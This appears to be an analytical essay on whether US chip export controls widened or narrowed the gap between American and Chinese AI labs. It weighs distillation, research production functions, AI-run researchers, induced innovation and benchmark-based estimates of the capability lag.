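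Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens for its distilled models, or 0.03 percent of the number it used to pre-train V3. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting data from its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates the amount at perhaps 100 billion tokens.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of industrial-scale distillation since late 2024. Their advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation was common practice worldwide. The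 ministry also said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). If so, distillation could at least save those developers money on their cheaper models.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, disagrees with the agencies about how much distillation matters. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training, with more environments and more compute, and Lambert argues that a company cannot get the infrastructure for that by copying outputs. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, yet on some benchmarks it beats Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading American models. Lambert thinks Z.ai is probably far more compute-efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make $A_L/A_F$ less than 1. But he also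 gives reasons why the benchmarks make Z.ai look better than it is: the model handles only text, it is probably narrower than its American rivals, and Z.ai releases models within days of finishing them, while the American labs spend months on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models that they have not released.

Epoch AI accepts that a follower must do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, but still considers distillation the best explanation for how labs with less compute keep up. It expects the gap to narrow several-fold. If that means a factor of three or four, a tenfold gap would shrink to about threefold. To close the remaining gap, the follower would need its own methods to be about three times as efficient as the leader's.

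Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy. Olmo 3 used less data and the mini models had fewer parameters, but it is unclear how either saving converts into compute. Developers may also have tuned distilled models to the tests. The estimate could prove wrong if there is a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, or if leading labs reserve their best models for their own use or for selected customers, leaving followers only older models to learn from.

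The several-fold saving also applies only to training a model. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips still has a tenth as many for serving its users. Even if it learns from a rival's outputs, it has far fewer chips for the experiments that might help it overtake that rival.

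## Whether researchers' ingenuity can stand in for experiments

A laboratory that cannot copy enough efficiency gains from its rivals has to find its own. It needs researchers to think of new methods and compute to test them in experiments. Research can therefore make up for a shortage of chips only if ingenuity can replace some of those experiments.

### The research production function

A production function is a formula for the output that a set of inputs yields. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, applies a common one to AI research. Algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

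$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$

Here $\theta$ sets the overall pace. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before. If $\lambda$ is below 1, people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. $R$ is research effort, which combines experiment compute $K$ with the number of researchers $N$:

$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)N^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$

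The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

Suppose a leader has one unit each of researchers and experiment compute, and the weights are equal, so its research effort is 1. A follower has as many researchers but a tenth of the experiment compute. If $\sigma$ is 2, the follower's effort is $(0.5\sqrt{0.1} + 0.5)^2$, or 0.43. It can match the leader by employing 2.8 times as many researchers, which it might well afford if it pays them half as much as the leader does.

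If $\sigma$ is 0.5, its effort is $1/(0.5/0.1 + 0.5)$, or about 0.18. Even an unlimited number of researchers would raise that only to 0.20.

| Elasticity | Follower's research effort with as many researchers as the leader | Researchers it needs to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | No number is enough |
| 0.71 | 0.24 | No number is enough |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 81× |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10× |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 2.5× |

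The formula is unreliable at the extremes. With an elasticity of 2, for example, it implies that a laboratory with no chips would do a quarter as much research as the leader.

A shortfall in research effort eventually becomes a shortfall in efficiency. If two laboratories' research effort grows at the same steady rate and neither learns from the other, then

$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \left(\frac{R_L}{R_F}\right)^{\lambda/(1-\phi)}$

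Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the exponent at about 1, based on rough evidence that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. With that exponent and an elasticity of 2.58, the follower would settle at a little under half the leader's efficiency, much as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. At an elasticity of 0.5, the follower's efficiency would be low enough to turn a tenfold gap in chips into a 55-fold gap in effective compute.

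### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending choices of four developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. (Those years make 25 observations, though the paper's main table reports 27.) They assumed that each developer chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. The production function then implies

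$\ln\frac{K}{N} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$

where $w$ is a researcher's pay and $r$ is the price of a unit of compute. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, the developer uses more compute per researcher, and $\sigma$ is the strength of that response.

The data are rough. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Pay comes from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where these are available, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. No developer publishes its experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, because The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

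One estimate, with compute measured in raw operations, put the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, developers bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run, meaning trials about as large as its final training run. They calculated this number by dividing experiment compute by the compute of that run. If researchers can learn just as much from trials a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but the estimated elasticity is the same as long as that fraction stays constant. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity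 of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer reverses because final training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory responds by using six times as much experiment compute per researcher. The elasticity is then 2.58, since $2^{2.58}$ is about 6. Suppose the laboratory's final training runs have also become six times as large. An experiment of that size needs six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much, yet the laboratory runs as many of them per researcher as before. By this measure the elasticity is zero, because a threefold price rise has not reduced the number of experiments the laboratory buys per researcher.

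Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The raw-compute version has better data. But if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The assumption about experiment compute is most harmful in the near-frontier version. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments does not vary across companies or years. The regression can then explain only differences in staff numbers, which hardly varied with relative prices once training compute was taken into account. The result is weak evidence about experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

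The raw-compute estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper nevertheless describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

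### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers' budgets show how much they value experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies split their R&D compute spending between final training runs and other work. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from documents that investors received and journalists saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, spread over several years. Epoch AI counted the research spending as $2 billion for 2024 alone.

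| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs of released models | Other R&D compute per $1 on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Besides experiments, the last column includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. All three estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models.

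If followers can learn from leaders which methods work, they should need fewer experiments and spend more of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not.

Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as final runs. In the table, everything other than the final runs at OpenAI cost about nine times as much as those runs. An error of constant size would not affect their elasticity estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

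The Chinese companies trail OpenAI by much more in total R&D compute spending than in research spending relative to their final training runs. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. But its ratio of spending on other research to spending on final runs was 2.8 times MiniMax's and 1.3 times Z.ai's. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

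A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can run as many near-frontier experiments as the leader if it makes its final run and its experiments ten times smaller. In the near-frontier version of the model, it loses no research effort, even though the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is zero. It finds methods as fast as the leader, but for smaller models, and some methods show their value only at scale. If it tried to train a model as large as the leader's, it could run only a tenth as many experiments of that size.

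### The case for easier substitution

Researchers have argued over this elasticity mainly because it matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating pace with no additional hardware. Such an explosion cannot go far if experiments limit progress. Epoch AI pointed out that economists estimate the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and both inputs had equal weight, an unlimited supply of researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

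Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI than in manufacturing. Manufacturing estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

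Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to adapt how they work to a new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but AI researchers that think quickly might do it in days or weeks.

AI researchers also have more ways to save compute than a factory has to save machinery. They can run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones and improve every part of the software. Only one of these has to work, so Forethought thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

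The most disputed of its reasons is that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms raise the effective compute of both, so the ratio between them stays the same.

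Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. But Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency progress has historically depended on growth in compute, so the larger runs may themselves have helped keep progress steady. In that case, past progress would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

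Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, experiments would not hold back an intelligence explosion until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Even on this optimistic range, a chip-constrained laboratory with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute would need between 10 and 81 times as many researchers to match the leader's research effort. A company cannot hire that many, though an intelligence explosion could supply the equivalent labour.

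### When the researchers run on chips

Until recently, a country with few chips could at least train more engineers. AI systems that do research make labour itself a use of compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the research workforce becomes

$N = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$

$H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and $c$ is the compute one AI researcher needs at reference efficiency. A laboratory with many human researchers still has an advantage as long as $H$ is the larger term. Once the second term is larger, a laboratory short of chips is also short of researchers.

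The laboratories report, based on their own figures, that this term is growing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

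In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude models had made them roughly four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. METR, which does not sell AI models, surveyed technical workers, who put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, though that figure is also self-reported.

Anthropic also compared how well Claude and human researchers make decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025, though these figures again come from Anthropic itself.

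Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, a share of which AI can do. He assumes the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61, so any task that AI cannot do holds back the rest. The output of the AI workforce depends on the number of chips and on how efficiently the models run on them.

His formula can be applied to two laboratories with the same number of human researchers. Suppose the leader can run AI researchers equivalent to ten times its human staff, and the follower, with a tenth of the chips, can run AI researchers equivalent to its human staff. Research effort is set at 1 for human researchers working alone.

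| Share of research tasks AI can do | Leader's research effort | Follower's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 2.0 |

The follower gains nothing when AI becomes able to do 90 percent of the tasks instead of half, because it already uses all its chips and can only spread them over more tasks. If a new method then doubles the efficiency of both laboratories' AI researchers, the leader's effort rises from 11 to 20 and the follower's from 2 to 3. The multiplier argument thus applies to research labour in this example, because a shared efficiency gain widens the gap in research effort even though the ratio of chips stays the same.

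Tadepalli built the model to ask whether AI research could accelerate by itself with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. He finds that the compute needed to run AI researchers must fall fast enough, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. To meet the first condition, each doubling of total research effort must yield at least one doubling of efficiency. He estimates that it yields 1.07 doublings (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). The corresponding estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

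Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, a figure he says should not be read as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. His estimates of efficiency growth come from four sources that differ by about a factor of ten, and uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it covers only half of a follower's problem. A chip running an AI researcher cannot also run an experiment, and AI researchers propose experiments too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. If this is right, experiments will still need far more chips than the AI researchers who design them.

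Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the leaders are to acceleration of this kind. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, they calculate that research effort would have to rise by at least 15 percent for each additional point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, it comes to about 9 percent per point.

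They expect the figure to be rising, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones. Epoch AI likewise described the gains in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects that to change within a few years, because companies with the most chips can run more of the best AI systems on their own research. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap did not.

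## Whether scarcity of chips caused the efficiency

In the models of research described so far, a shortage of compute is only a handicap. According to the substitution argument, scarcity also drives invention, which economists call induced innovation. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms invent ways to use less of it. When wages rise, for example, engineers design machines that save labour. By the same reasoning, export controls that make chips scarce in China would lead Chinese engineers to develop methods that save computation.

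### What the claim requires

The controls backfired only if they caused some of the efficiency gains that Chinese laboratories made after 2022. This excludes gains that would have come anyway, such as a method that DeepSeek was already developing or one that an American laboratory would have published a few months later.

The gains must also outweigh the lost compute. A laboratory with a third of the chips it would otherwise have comes out ahead only if scarcity more than triples its efficiency. Any method it publishes helps its American rivals too.

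Hicks's reasoning also applies less directly to AI than to wages, because the laboratories that use the most compute gain the most by saving it. On Denain and Wu's estimates of R&D compute spending, a technique that cuts compute needs by 10 percent would save OpenAI $500 million a year and Z.ai about $22 million. Each chip-hour saved is probably worth more to Z.ai than the market price, since it can't easily buy another, but it would have to be worth 23 times the market price to give Z.ai the same incentive as OpenAI.

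Scarcity can still push a larger share of Chinese research into saving compute, but the total savings may not exceed those of richer laboratories.

### Azhar and Petrovic's estimate

The most detailed case for the claim comes from a group of mostly American writers and researchers who toured Chinese AI laboratories from 26 April to 4 May 2026. Kevin Xu, an investor on the trip, estimates in Interconnected (2026) that they spoke to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading laboratories. Two other members, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, wrote an essay for Azhar's newsletter Exponential View, which Huxiu published in an authorised Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). The Chinese title compares Chinese AI to Toyota's victory over Detroit. Toyota developed its production system when steel was expensive and capital scarce, and ended up with costs that American carmakers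 could not match.

Every laboratory told the visitors that it was short of compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Several accept a change to their methods only if it improves efficiency by at least 20 percent. From this and from figures on chips, Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Their argument has five steps:

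1. In 2023 the American AI industry had three times as much compute as the Chinese one. By early 2026 it had nearly eight times as much.
2. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories therefore had about as much compute as American ones had had two years earlier.
3. About half of China's compute serves users, so the half left for training matches the American level of mid-2023.
4. If both countries used the same methods, Chinese models should be at least two years behind.
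5. DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts it at eight.

The figures in the first two steps are consistent. If China's stock grew in two years from a third of the 2023 American level to all of it, it tripled. The American stock must then have grown eightfold, or 2.8-fold a year, to end up eight times as large as China's.

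The third step depends on an assumption about how much compute China uses for inference. Azhar and Petrovic support it with an estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. An editor's note in Huxiu points out that the official count had only passed 140 trillion a day in March. If inference takes less than half of China's compute, Chinese laboratories have more for training than the essay assumes. American companies also use much of their compute for inference, so if both sides use half for it, the ratio of training compute is still eight.

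The range of four to seven can be roughly reproduced from these figures with the lag formula given earlier. A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute that trails by $t$ years must be more efficient than the leader by a factor of

$\frac{A_F}{A_L} = \frac{8}{G^t}$

where $G$ is the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. With $G$ at 2.8, a lag of eight months requires an advantage of 4.0 times, and a lag of three months requires 6.2 times.

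### The missing efficiency growth

The fourth step is the weak point because it assumes that training efficiency is constant. On that assumption, a Chinese laboratory with as much compute as American laboratories had in mid-2023 would produce models only as good as theirs were then. But a laboratory that trains a model in late 2025 uses the methods of late 2025, many of which are published. Its model would be far better than a 2023 model trained with the same compute, even if its engineers were no more inventive than anyone else's.

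To correct for this, $G$ should include the efficiency growth that all laboratories share. The table uses growth rates from the earlier estimates and keeps the eightfold gap in compute.

| Shared efficiency growth per year | Lag expected if both sides are equally efficient | Chinese advantage implied by an 8-month lag | Chinese advantage implied by a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as in the essay) | 24 months | 4.0× | 6.2× |
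| 3× | 12 months | 1.9× | 4.7× |
| 6× | 9 months | 1.2× | 3.9× |
| 10× | 7 months | 0.9× | 3.5× |

With threefold growth, the usual estimate, half of the expected two-year lag disappears, and CAISI's eight-month estimate implies that Chinese laboratories are about twice as efficient as American ones. Tenfold growth would explain CAISI's estimate without any efficiency advantage. The threefold row is the safest, because the higher rates partly reflect catching up with existing models.

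Three other things could explain much of the remaining advantage.

The essay includes data centres in Malaysia and Singapore but does not mention smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that these make up a fifth of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the essay's figures exclude all of them, the true gap would be 6.4 times instead of eight, and the twofold advantage would fall to about 1.5.

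Both estimates of the lag rely on benchmark scores, which Azhar and Petrovic acknowledge developers can inflate. If training aimed at benchmarks hides four months of an actual 12-month lag, Chinese laboratories trail by exactly as much as the table predicts for equally efficient ones.

Epoch AI expects distillation, which is training on stronger models' outputs, to narrow the gap several-fold. A factor of three would more than account for the advantage implied by an eight-month lag.

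Assuming a three-month lag, the optimistic end of DeepSeek's own range, more of the advantage remains. Correcting for smuggled chips reduces it from 4.7 times to about 3.7, and then allowing for a threefold gain from distillation reduces it to about 1.2.

One correction goes in the other direction, because the eightfold gap is between countries but laboratories train the models. The essay notes that five American companies control most of their country's training compute, while China's is split among many more. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by another member of the tour, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. If a leading American laboratory has 30 times as much compute as a Chinese one, then with an eight-month lag, threefold efficiency growth and the same deductions for smuggling and distillation, the Chinese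 laboratory would still be nearly twice as efficient. But American laboratories use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs of the models they release, so a ratio of total compute probably exaggerates the gap between the models being compared. The laboratories do not publish the figures needed to check this.

Azhar and Petrovic also cite prices as evidence of efficiency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs 11 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token, though Azhar and Petrovic consider the two models comparable in some respects. Z.ai claims a gross margin of 50 percent on its GLM-5 model, so Chinese companies do not seem to be selling at a loss. But prices include profit, and Anthropic may earn a much larger margin than Z.ai, in which case the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in price.

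The visitors' impressions also need some discounting. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a British visitor's account, calls the labs' efficiency breakthroughs genuine but notes that the guests played a part in the companies' international marketing.

### Other reasons for Chinese laboratories to be efficient

Even a real advantage of two or three times would not show that export controls caused it. The timing weakens the causal claim for DeepSeek, the usual example. World Economic Forum (2025) says the controls "prompted a burst of improvisation and efficiency innovation" in China, but also reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm that created DeepSeek, stockpiled A100 chips before the restrictions began. Several other Chinese firms did the same, buying tens of thousands. DeepSeek then bought H800s lawfully and trained V3 on only 2,048 of them. In ChinaTalk's *AI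 Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim says that leading systems of the time used around 20,000 chips, few enough that the controls would not have had an immediate effect.

DeepSeek therefore developed latent attention and its version of mixture of experts when it had enough chips for the models it was training, though perhaps not for all the experiments it wanted to run. Only the software that works around the H800's slow links clearly resulted from the controls, and it mostly recovered performance that the controls had taken away.

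Efficiency was also improving quickly before the controls, and in laboratories that never faced them. The estimate of threefold growth a year covers 2012 to 2023, nearly all of it before the restrictions. V3 was on that trend or moderately ahead of it, so at most its lead over the trend needs a special explanation.

American companies are short of compute too. Microsoft and Anthropic have both said the shortage cost them considerable revenue, according to Huxiu. If scarcity produces efficiency, it should do so in the United States as well as China, and export controls can explain only the difference between the two countries' efficiency gains.

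Chinese start-ups would have fewer chips than OpenAI even if the controls ended, because they have far less money. They raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American start-ups raised $285 billion. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan blamed the start-ups' chip shortage on both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese companies in AI, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Azhar and Petrovic answer that money is not the only cause of the shortage, which is surely right for the large Chinese technology companies. But a company that can't afford a larger cluster has the same reason to economise as one that isn't allowed to buy it. Mistral, which could buy any chip it could afford, released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a few months before DeepSeek's V2.

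Competition is another possible cause. War on the Rocks reports that price wars between Chinese laboratories have destroyed profit margins across the industry. A company in a price war needs cheap inference however many chips it has. Azhar and Petrovic themselves list this rivalry among the reasons for China's efficiency, along with open publication and the movement of researchers between companies. They found that laboratories could care more about beating rivals in Shanghai or Hangzhou than about catching up with San Francisco.

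These causes are compatible, and scarcity may have strengthened some of them. A laboratory with too few chips to explore every idea on its own has more to gain from an open community that shares results. ByteDance, which has more money and compute than the other Chinese laboratories, is the main exception to their openness. That is consistent with scarcity encouraging sharing, though large companies have other reasons for secrecy.

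### What Chinese laboratories say about chips

Leaders of Chinese AI labs rarely describe the shortage as an advantage. The companies that Azhar and Petrovic visited in 2026 made the same complaint about chips as Liang Wenfeng had in 2024. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that at the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20 percent. One speaker thought even that estimate might be "highly optimistic".

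Later in the year, after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage could worsen over the next two years. Z.ai's Tang Jie was more confident. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", Hindustan Times reports.

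Such statements are compatible with induced innovation, since Hicks's idea is that a shortage can prompt firms to innovate, and it can do so while still harming them. The statements are better evidence on whether the efficiency gains outweigh the lost compute. If scarcity had left these companies better off, their leaders would have little reason to want more chips. The speakers have an interest in complaining, because a shortage excuses delays and strengthens requests for state support, but their complaint has been consistent since 2024, in private meetings as well as in public.

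A shortage of chips can also put the companies that are supposed to innovate out of business. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must release new models regularly to attract investment. An investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that engineers without chips might change jobs or leave the country.

### Studies of controls and innovation

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tested whether Chinese research changed direction. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving compute, including smaller models and more efficient inference and training. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese count in each quarter and compared the difference with that in the third quarter of 2022, the last before the controls. Chinese output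 on these topics then rose relative to American output, as induced innovation would predict.

The method can't show that the controls caused the rise. The researchers compared numbers of papers instead of shares, and their figures show that China's total output of AI papers grew until it was the largest in the world, so the number of papers on almost any AI topic would have risen too. They also counted each author separately, so growth in the size of Chinese teams would look like growth in research. The data cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether the rise had already begun. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls and drew researchers everywhere into work on language models, which are expensive to run. Many of the topics, such as running models on phones, have little to do with training frontier models.

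For hardware, Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 *Management Science* study by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that American restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese firms to replace foreign technology with their own. This is plausible for chips, since the controls give Huawei customers that Nvidia would otherwise have served.

The controls do not stop Chinese laboratories from reading American papers, so they create no protected market for Chinese algorithms. Even when a domestic product replaces a foreign one, it may not be as good. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, roughly matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Huxiu.

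Economists have studied induced innovation most thoroughly in environmental regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Porter and van der Linde (1995), who argued that well-designed rules can prompt inventions that recover some, or even more than all, of the cost of compliance. It also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules can induce cleaner technology and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Evidence that a constraint changes the direction of invention is therefore easier to find than evidence that it leaves firms better off. Chip controls are also a harsher test than most environmental rules because they restrict Chinese companies but not their American competitors.

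The tighter rules of late 2026 offer a more direct test of the claim. If scarcity produced enough efficiency to make up for lost chips, losing access to rented Nvidia chips abroad should not put Chinese laboratories further behind for long. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November, cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips, and says the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a longer lag would not show which measure caused it. New methods also take time to reach released models. Latent attention took 21 months to reach GLM-5, so any that Chinese engineers invent in response to the new rules may not appear until 2028.

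## What the compute gap and the capability gap have done since 2023

The two arguments lead to different predictions for the period since 2023. Under the multiplier argument, the capability lag depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, so Chinese models should fall further behind as the ratio grows. Under the substitution argument, the lag can stay short even as the ratio grows, because laboratories without enough chips find better methods.

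In Azhar and Petrovic's figures, the compute gap grew from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold by early 2026, and American compute grew 2.8-fold a year. If both countries are equally efficient and their efficiency triples each year, then by the lag formula the lag should have lengthened from about 6 months to about 12. Under the substitution argument, the lag could have grown much less, or not at all.

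### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Like the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the index can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

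For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scores 145.1. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scores 146.8, so American models had passed K2 Thinking's level nearly seven months earlier. The lag grows daily until a stronger Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, which explains some of the range.

For open models, Epoch AI reports an average lag of only four months since January 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this may not mean that Chinese laboratories are catching up, because the two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Four months also looks short for a gap that averaged eight index points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

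Scores also change between editions of the index. In an earlier edition, DeepSeek V3.2 had 144.6 points and o3 had 146.8, while in a later one they had 146.5 and 147.3. DeepSeek's deficit shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8 although neither model had changed. Leading American models gain roughly a point a month, so the revision alone shortened the estimated lag by about a month. The margins of error are larger than this revision. Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points in the later edition, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which extends from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, but the estimated lag for any single model is still rough.

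The choice of index matters even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, was behind the US frontier. The lag was about a month and a half on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and about five months on Epoch AI's.

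Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each benchmark by hand and gives 58 percent of the total to tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and short coding problems. K3 is strong at these but weaker at research-level mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. If extended, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. The figure for Epoch AI's index is scaling01's own calculation from preliminary results, and its margin of error allows a lag of about three to seven months.

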